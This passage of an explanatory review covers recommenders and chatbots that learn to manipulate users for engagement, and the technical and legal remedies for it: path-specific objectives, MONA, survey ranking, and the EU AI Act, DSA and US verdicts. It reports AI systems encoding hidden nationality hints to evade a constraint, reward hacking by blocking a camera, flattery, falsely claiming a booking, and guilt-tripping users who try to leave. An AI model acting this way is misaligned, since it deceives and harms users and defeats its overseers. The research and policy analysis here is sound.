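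So both of the 2022 baselines can recommend harmful influence. Combining them with current preferences offers some protection, because Derek's misery would then count against the plan, but whether it would count enough depends on the weights. Initial preferences are also just the ones a person had when measurement began, so if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he joined, a system that protected his initial preferences would keep him one.

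The last row is the paper's own proposal, which is to choose a policy that no version of the person would rank below inaction and that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This rules out harm as judged by any version of the person, but for Bob it permits only inaction. It also requires defining inaction, which is hard for a recommender because even an unranked feed has to put something first.

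Better mathematics won't remove the need to choose whose preferences count. The paper points out that changing the story in an example, while keeping all the numbers the same, can reverse most people's verdict on it. If the system were urging Bob to take up exercise that he dreaded at first and later loved, many people would approve. The paper's conclusion is still mildly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled this question.

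### Asking people what they value

A platform can also optimize for what people say they want, either instead of engagement or alongside it. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) urges platforms to survey users about what they value over the long term and to optimize for that. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideal preferences drew somewhat fewer clicks than those based on actual preferences, but people felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more.

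People's stated preferences are at least fairly consistent. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults divided coins among kinds of news and later arranged their own feeds. Their coin allocations were closer to the feeds they arranged than to an engagement-maximizing feed. However, both measures reflect considered choices, and people can be consistently wrong about what is good for them.

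Meta has used survey answers in ranking Facebook Reels. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests, then trained a small model to predict the answers. When Meta's earlier rules labelled a video as a true interest, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. With the new model, they agreed 63.2% of the time. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

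The change probably improved the matching. But the predicted answer is only one input to a ranking that still counts engagement, and the question measures interest rather than benefit.

Another Meta team chose its survey question because the answers predicted return visits. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video had been worth the person's time left it at 78%. A company that picks survey questions this way will tend to discard those that measure benefit without predicting use, much as A/B testing discards features that don't increase use.

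The chosen question has some value to users. Answers to it correlated with answers about time well spent (0.63), and in a 14-day A/B test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% while sessions per user rose by 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any long-run value to users.

People also forget to update their stated preferences while their clicks keep training the system. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people during ordinary viewing. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may propose a preference for avoiding such clips. It then inserts and removes videos, and sends YouTube simulated viewing signals to steer the recommendations.

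Fifteen people used either this version or one in which they had to revise their preferences without prompts. After ten days, 49.3% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3% in the other group. The prompted group revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, and the others 0.14 times. The groups were tiny, but the gap suggests that a settings page alone will achieve little. The prompts also carry a risk, because software that proposes preferences can influence what users prefer.

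Ranking by broader values doesn't guarantee that users benefit either. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by values they had endorsed in a questionnaire, then asked them which of two feeds reflected a given value more. This tested whether people could see the difference, but not whether they were better off.

The largest trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested feeds ranked by values that researchers had chosen. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives favoured material such as credible news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together, they reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent about 22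 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Although hostility fell, people's well-being didn't detectably change, and they reported more negative experiences on the platforms. The browser extension that re-ranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so the trial may have missed much of people's use.

### Remedies that become training data

Most of these schemes leave a learner trained for engagement in place, unlike the paired training that reduced simulated addiction by rewarding one learner for less use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that such a learner can make a well-meant intervention increase use. To discourage late-night viewing, a large short-video platform promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. In a randomized experiment, the campaign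 raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended.

Luo and colleagues trace this to the recommender. It had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would watch, and data from the campaign let it correct that. Their later feeds contained more celebrity content, even after the reminders stopped. These viewers may have enjoyed the better match, so the result doesn't prove compulsion, but nobody at the platform had intended to keep them up later.

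A company could show users random recommendations to help it forecast changes in their preferences and protect them from unwanted ones. But if the engagement-maximizing system also trains on users' responses to these recommendations, it will learn new ways to keep people watching.

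## Can an objective be built that gives the system no reason to influence the user?

Carroll and colleagues' penalty is meant to outweigh a recommender's incentive to change its users, but it does not remove that incentive. Another approach is to redesign the score so that changing a user does not increase it.

Suppose a news site shows a reader either a moderate or a provocative article today, and another article tomorrow. He clicks on the moderate article with probability 0.6 and on the provocative one with probability 0.5. The moderate article doesn't change his opinions, so his chance of clicking tomorrow is also 0.6. The provocative one makes him more partisan and raises that chance to 0.9. The expected total is 1.2 clicks with the moderate article and 1.4 with the provocative one, so a system that maximizes total clicks shows the provocative one.

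### Finding the incentive in a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for such reasons with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what affects what. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the same technique to find the two routes from a recommendation to its reward. On the news site, one runs directly from the article to clicks, and the other runs through the reader's opinions.

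A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can change its expected reward through that variable. The test keeps the system's best choice fixed and lets only the variable respond as if the system had chosen differently. The incentive exists if this changes the expected reward for every optimal policy. Here the best choice is the provocative article, worth 1.4 clicks. If the reader's opinions developed as though he had seen the moderate article, the provocative article would be worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 clicks. The expected reward changes, so the system has an incentive to control his opinions.

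Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's decision through that variable to its reward. Designers can therefore rule out some incentives without knowing any probabilities. But the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and designers must already know which arrows belong in it.

One redesign rewards the system for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions, instead of the number of real clicks. His opinions may still change, but the change no longer affects the reward. The system still has a reason to find articles that he would like if he kept his original opinions.

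### A predictor that has learned from influenced readers

The redesign works only if the predictor describes the reader as they were before the system influenced them. A company would normally train it on past click records. If those records include people who clicked more after seeing provocative articles, the predictor will predict 1.4 total clicks from showing a provocative article today, and the system will again score highest by showing it.

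Everitt and colleagues foresaw this and suggested training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would receive if the site offered it on its own. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, points out that the safe and unsafe predictors have the same diagram. It proposes asking whether the system would learn a different policy if people reacted differently to its recommendations. If so, the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting tampering similarly makes a comparison with a world where recommendations can't change anyone.

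According to Kenton and colleagues, an ordinary diagram reliably shows incentives only if the rules governing everything except the system's decisions don't depend on one another. These rules do depend on one another with the unsafe predictor, because how readers react to articles determines what the predictor learns.

X's feed ranks posts by predicting each user's actions from their history, which includes the effects of earlier recommendations, so the design may be less safe than it looks.

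### Leaving out one route to the reward

Freezing a reader's opinions is a special case of a general method. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, because designers may have no ethical way to rank them. Another example is a share price that the law forbids a trader to manipulate.

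A path-specific objective counts an action's effect on the reward along permitted routes and leaves out the route through the delicate state. If U is total reward, a is the action and Z is the delicate state, then

ordinary objective = U(a, Z(a))

path-specific objective = U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action, such as showing the moderate article. Under the ordinary objective, the reader's opinions develop as they would after the action itself. Under the path-specific one, the calculation uses the opinions he would have had after the default action. The provocative article now scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and the moderate one still scores 1.2, so the system shows the moderate one.

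A myopic learner would make the same choice, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. But a system with a path-specific objective can still plan ahead through permitted routes. Suppose a clear explainer gets 0.55 clicks today, but the reader finds it useful enough to make an average of 1.2 visits tomorrow instead of one. If his opinions stay the same, the explainer scores 0.55 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.27. The path-specific system would show the explainer, but the myopic learner wouldn't.

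To train such a system, designers draw the causal diagram, mark the delicate parts and estimate how those parts would develop by default. The most principled estimate comes from simulating a policy they trust, such as random recommendations. They can also assume a simple rule for natural change, or hold the delicate parts fixed. For each possible action, they then simulate everything else while the delicate parts follow their default course, and train the system on the resulting reward. The default course must not depend on the action, or the system will again have an incentive to influence the delicate parts.

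### Readers who change anyway

If the provocative article gets 0.65 clicks today instead of 0.5, its path-specific score is 0.65 + 0.6 = 1.25. That is higher than 1.2, so the system shows it, and the reader becomes just as partisan as he would have under the ordinary objective. The path-specific objective removes the reward for changing him but does not prevent the change.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates the two cases. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been as good a choice had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. Under the ordinary objective in the original example, a moderate article that also made the reader partisan would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The system would switch to that article, so in this technical sense it showed the provocative one in order to change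 him. Under the path-specific objective, making him partisan adds nothing to the moderate article's 1.2. The system would stay with the provocative article at 1.25, so the change is a side effect. Ward and colleagues also prove that the same chain of arrows permits both an instrumental control incentive and intention.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing the incentive protects people only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they also raise the possibility that the content a person finds most interesting is what would radicalize them. Milli and colleagues' audit gives some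 reason to worry about this, since Twitter's ranking selected angrier and more partisan political tweets, which it could do without any plan to change its users.

The 2022 paper's first experiment is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With the path-specific objective, the agent's score is calculated as if pushing had not moved the person, so it takes the long path. But if the person is already in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. A recommender trained this way could similarly feed extreme articles to a reader whom it had made extreme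 by accident.

The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. The researchers treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the system to influence their loyalty to the site. Population-based training still copied the best recommenders, but scored them as if readers' interests had followed their default course. Across 100 runs, all three ways of estimating that course reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy. They added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

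Interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, because the simulated readers become keener on whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

### What designers would have to know

The score of 1.1 describes a reader who has seen the provocative article but holds the opinions of someone who hasn't. The site could measure the 1.4 and the 1.2 in an A/B test, but not the 1.1, because it has no such reader to observe. As Farquhar and colleagues explain, experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over more than one step. A company would need a good simulation of its users or assumptions it couldn't fully test. It would also need a way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult for beliefs.

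Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate, and including only opinions and tastes is not enough to prevent compulsion tactics. In the earlier example of two videos, a far-sighted learner preferred the cliffhanger to the self-contained video, by 21.5 to 19. If only opinions and tastes are delicate, the cliffhanger still scores higher, because it works through curiosity. If curiosity is delicate too, tomorrow's session counts as its usual length, so the cliffhanger scores 8 + 9 = 17, below the self-contained video's 19. But the system would then get no credit for the extra viewing that a cliffhanger brings to a good serial, even if viewers enjoy the suspense.

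*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that a correct label can fail if another variable acts as a proxy for the one it protects. Suppose designers mark the reader's opinions as delicate but not the list of accounts he follows. The provocative article leads him to follow partisan accounts, and he clicks on their posts. If all of tomorrow's extra clicks come from those posts, the article's score returns to 1.4, and his opinions may change as he reads. The risk is realistic, because in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists.

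Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that fixes for a related problem, reward tampering, will work for recommenders. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the mechanism that calculates its reward. Several proposed fixes assume that what they protect doesn't affect what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet that condition, because people's interests affect the clicks it learns from.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think the frozen preference model could work in principle but would go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting few political articles. To update the model safely, a company would have to separate the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway, and they see no "quick fix" for this. Refreshing the model every month wouldn't solve the problem, because a system that planned beyond the next refresh could gain by changing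 people's opinions before it happened.

Simulating a default policy allows for natural change, but it doesn't determine whose preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* groups path-specific objectives with those that serve the preferences a person would have developed naturally. A path-specific objective could therefore still push Derek, the would-be poet, into a life he would hate.

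### Replacing later rewards with a judgement

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related method at Google DeepMind, mainly with future, more capable AI agents in mind. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains a system to choose each action by

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. They describe Everitt and colleagues' recommender as a special case in which the reward from real clicks has disappeared entirely.

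On the news site, an editor might give the moderate article an approval of 0 and the provocative one −0.1. Even if the provocative article gets 0.65 clicks today, its total is 0.55, so the moderate article ranks higher with 0.6. MONA can therefore discourage a side effect that the path-specific objective doesn't account for, if the editor foresees it.

In one test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model had to summarize each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did not learn to do this, and it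 scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The hints returned when the researchers changed the source of approval. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the summary and used the result as the approval, instead of judging the summary itself. The model that wrote the summaries then learned to influence the frozen model.

Companies that run recommenders usually estimate long-term value from what past users did, and they could easily mistake that estimate for the approval MONA requires. YouTube's 2016 forecasts of session length, for instance, resemble MONA's approval, but they were based on observed sessions, so they could reward any tactic that had lengthened those sessions. To get MONA's protection, YouTube would have needed approval from people judging whether a video seemed good for the viewer.

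People can't judge billions of recommendations, so a company would have to train a model to imitate their judgements. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in another of the original test environments, a simple game in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original data, an ordinary learner cheated 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated, and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The best agent with learned approval didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

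MONA also can't stop tactics that are rewarded within a single step. Flattery can earn a chatbot a good rating immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA doesn't solve this. A short horizon may even make some tactics more attractive. In one example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, clickbait gains attention today but loses the site its users' trust, so a one-step learner always uses it, while a learner with a longer horizon avoids it. An overseer could penalize clickbait, but would first have to recognize it.

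In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. That could expose a chatbot that falsely claimed to have made a booking. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back tactics that take several steps. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the transplant patient felt wonderful after skipping a dose, so a rating given afterwards would have rewarded the dangerous advice.

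### Use on live products

The researchers tested path-specific objectives in two simulations, and tested MONA on programming problems, invented loan applications and the camera game. None of these experiments involved a live recommender or chatbot.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseers can't understand, and because they expect that developers can notice and correct most harmful behaviour for now. The second reason is less convincing for products whose makers measure success by engagement, because a compulsion tactic can look like an improvement, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did in OpenAI's A/B test.

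A chatbot company could try a simple version of MONA by rewarding each reply for its immediate quality and for how well a reviewer thinks it would serve the user later. The company would leave return visits out of training and would also have to stop using them to choose which version to release, since that choice could select the same tactics again.

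## Does the law require that someone intended the manipulation?

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to increase return visits, and the chatbot learns to tell lonely users that it will suffer if they leave. Nobody at the company wrote that line or asked for it. Whether the company has broken the law depends on which law applies. Liability under some laws depends on what the company meant to do, under others on what it knew or should have foreseen, and under others mainly on what the product did to people.

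### "Purposefully" and "effect" in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and has four conditions:

- A company puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
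- The distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition seems to require a purpose, but the third seems not to. The drafting history favours the broader reading, because the Commission's 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and lawmakers widened it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the final ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate.

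Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, published in February 2025, the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission explains that a system may learn manipulation from its training data, or because manipulation earns good ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. It cites Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on manipulation for the first possibility. It adds that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance.

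The Commission also says that the system itself can have the manipulative objective. Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that researchers could test without deciding whether a chatbot has a mind. By their definition, the chatbot pleads in order to keep the user if a plain goodbye would have been as good a choice, had that goodbye also been certain to keep the user.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't define "incidental". A chatbot's plea hardly seems incidental if training rewarded it thousands of times, but the company could argue that the chatbot had only imitated a romance novel. That argument might not help much, because the Commission expressly includes manipulation learned from training data.

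Precautions therefore matter a great deal. A regulator would ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Williams and colleagues' experiments make it harder for anyone who trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings to claim they didn't know the risk. No assessment or documentation can make a banned practice lawful, as *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, warns, but a record of careful testing could help show that the ban doesn't apply.

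### Small harms and unusual users

The harm requirement will exclude many compulsion tactics, such as the curiosity hook in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which took little more than a minute of people's time. However, the Commission says that brief, reversible effects may count if they occur frequently, and that the number of people affected may also count. Its example of psychological harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages "addiction-like behaviour", which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The chatbot that pleads with lonely users could fall under the ban if it had effects like these, but a chatbot that ends its answers with teasers probably wouldn't.

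Regulators would normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group. This could be a serious gap, because a chatbot can learn to target a small vulnerable minority, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. The Commission says authorities may instead look at specific individuals when manipulation is personalized, but they would first have to find those individuals.

The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce the bans. No published decision appears to have applied Article 5(1)(a) to an engagement-trained recommender or chatbot. *Chapter II* now lists ten prohibitions in Article 5, two more than the original Act, so lawmakers have been willing to add to them.

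### TikTok and responsibility for effects

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has led to more action. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design and algorithms create. The Commission can therefore bring a case without proving that anyone meant to hook users or that an algorithm learned to hook them.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, partly because endless scrolling keeps "rewarding" users with new videos and can put them on autopilot. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the Act makes platforms answerable for "the effects they can have on their users". TikTok called the findings entirely meritless.

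Endless scrolling is a feature that people built, but the next case came much closer to learned behaviour. On 6 November, the European Commission targeted the recommender itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that, according to officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials also said that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly.

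The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' stated preferences (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue.

This remedy is unusual because it changes what the system learns from, so it could remove tactics that nobody has identified. Its success depends on what replaces viewing time, since a feed trained on likes or return visits could learn other compulsion tactics.

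The accusation doesn't establish that TikTok's system discovered a compulsion tactic. A recommender that only predicts what each person will watch would also show more sad videos to someone who watches them. The DSA lets the Commission act on the risk in either case. This is sensible for protecting users, but it means that even a final decision might not settle whether the system discovered such a tactic.

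Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that case-by-case fixes won't be enough and that the EU needs binding design rules. The Commission has now proposed such rules.

### An off switch for something nobody built

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November and not yet law, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, which was proposed in September and is also not yet law, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

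Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, writes that the proposal would require services to let users switch off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. The words "reasonably foreseen" matter most for unplanned tactics, since a company could foresee a tactic it didn't design. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief written before the proposal, argue that manipulative and addictive patterns "predictably stem" from business models that depend on engagement. If regulators accept that, companies will struggle to argue that they didn't foresee these patterns.

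A separate article would forbid online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate" consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That wording doesn't require intent either. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. Consumer law could therefore apply to a free app that takes people's time without selling them anything.

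The off switch works for features such as autoplay and streaks, which engineers can turn off separately, but it works poorly for learned tactics. If a recommender has learned to end each visit on an unresolved question, no piece of code corresponds to that behavior, and the company may not know that it exists. To give users a real choice, the company would have to offer a second recommender trained towards a different goal.

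The Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) thinks this leaves too much work to users, and fears that companies will use the option to turn the features off as a defence against claims of manipulation. She notes that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

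The KIDS Act would go further for minors by requiring providers of companion and general chatbots to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Williams and colleagues had difficulty training over even ten steps, which suggests that testing with simulated users won't soon solve this problem.

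### What American juries had to find

In the United States, the main tests so far have come from lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said that using their apps from childhood had damaged her mental health. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in June. Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's lawsuit over children's safety, and a remedies order followed.

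The juries had to answer different legal questions, and an unplanned tactic would fare differently under each:

| Claim | What the jury had to find | Could an unplanned tactic qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (Los Angeles) | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this was a substantial cause of harm | Yes, if a careful company would have caught it |
| Failure to warn (Los Angeles) | The company knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | Yes, on the same condition |
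| Punitive damages (Los Angeles) | Clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud | Probably only if managers learned of the danger and consciously disregarded it |
| Deceptive practice (New Mexico) | The company knowingly made a false or misleading statement | Not by itself, but hiding the tactic could |
| Unconscionable practice (New Mexico) | The company took grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge or capacity | Possibly |

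So American law can already punish a company for carelessness about a tactic its system learned. The larger penalties depend on what the company knew, and companies learn about these tactics by examining their systems. If flattery like GPT-4o's harmed someone, evidence that staff had discussed it before release could show that the harm was a known risk rather than an accident.

Internal documents were important in this litigation, but they show different kinds of intent. In one chat quoted in court filings, Meta staff called Instagram a drug and said "we're basically pushers". The chat suggests some employees believed the product was habit-forming, but it doesn't identify a tactic or show that anyone chose one. In a 2015 email, Mark Zuckerberg listed a 12% increase in time spent among his goals. He was choosing a metric to increase, which by itself isn't design intent.

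The clearest evidence of design involves features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, which engineers built by hand and kept. Neither jury had to decide whether a ranking system had produced tactics that no one had designed. The verdicts don't bind other courts, and another trial opened in August 2026.

### Laws that name the hooks

A few legislators have tried to ban particular tactics. California's bill on companion chatbots originally required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". That is almost the textbook definition of a variable reward, and the rule would have applied whether or not anyone had planned the schedule. The legislature removed this provision before passing the law in 2025. The final version concentrates on preventing suicide, telling users that they are talking to a machine, and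 reminding minors to take breaks.

A 2026 Washington State law is closer to what De Freitas and colleagues found. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques with minors, including feigning loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. The law would plainly cover the chatbot in the opening example if its users were minors.

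In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that cover both what providers intend and what their products do. The draft bars providers from making addiction or dependence a design goal. A company could deny having had that goal if its chatbot had learned the behaviour on its own. But the draft also requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbids emotional companions from obstructing a user who wants to leave. An inspector could check those two requirements by using the app, without internal evidence of the company's intent.

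Rules that ban specific tactics are weak against a system that keeps learning, because blocking one tactic can lead the system to another, as in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation. A chatbot barred from feigning loneliness could learn that mentioning one more thing keeps users talking just as well.

### The argument about speech

The technology blog Techdirt has made the best-known case against the American verdicts. It asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same endless scroll and autoplay, but only videos of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted, Techdirt argues, so the harm must come from the content, which is speech. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Techdirt sees suing over "design" as a way around this protection. It also warns that smaller companies couldn't afford to defend such suits.

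The thought experiment shows that content is necessary, but not that design is harmless. A slot machine that never paid out wouldn't hook anyone either, yet its payout schedule still matters. Dezfouli and colleagues' choice task showed that the timing of rewards can steer people by itself. But Livella and colleagues' simulated engagement maximizer lost users when most of its content was harmless, which fits Techdirt's point. Content and design both contribute, but how much each matters in a real feed is an open question.

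Techdirt's objection is stronger against claims about ranking than against claims about autoplay, because a learned tactic in a feed consists of choices about which posts to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. But the Court expressly did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

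A company that says nobody planned the tactic can better defend itself against an accusation of malice, but it then has a harder time claiming that the tactic expressed its views.

Legal tests that depend on what a company knew also give companies a reason not to investigate. A firm that surveys its users and finds harm creates evidence for future plaintiffs, while a firm that measures only watch time can say it never knew. Rules based on effects, or on what a company should have foreseen, weaken this incentive. But under such rules, a regulator could mistake a harmless design choice, such as spacing out songs, for a compulsion tactic.

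### Proving that nobody planned it

A company would need more than an absence of incriminating emails to show that its chatbot had learned on its own to plead. The most useful records would be the definition of the reward at each date, the instructions given to the model, copies of the model saved before and after training, and the results of each live test.

With those, an investigator could say goodbye to several versions 1,000 times each. Suppose the results were as follows:

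| Version | Goodbyes that drew a plea |
|---|---|
| Before training on return visits | 5% |
| After training on return visits | 20% |
| Retrained with return visits removed from the reward | 6% |

The last two rows differ by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the reward for return visits would explain most of the pleading. If the last row were also 20%, investigators should look for another cause, such as a new instruction or examples written by staff.

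They would then need records of what people knew and decided. Design documents and changes to the instructions would show whether anyone had proposed the plea, and launch reviews would show who noticed it and when. If the model began pleading in March, a researcher reported it in May, and managers kept it in June because it helped retention, the tactic was unplanned until June and deliberate afterwards. A court could reasonably treat harm in April differently from harm in July.

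Outsiders can rarely get such records without legal power. American plaintiffs can demand them during a lawsuit, and the DSA allows the Commission to require large platforms to explain how they design and test their recommenders. Neither power is much use if the company has deleted the old models and the reward code, because nobody could then repeat the training. Requiring companies to keep both for a few years would probably do more to settle these cases than defining intent more precisely.
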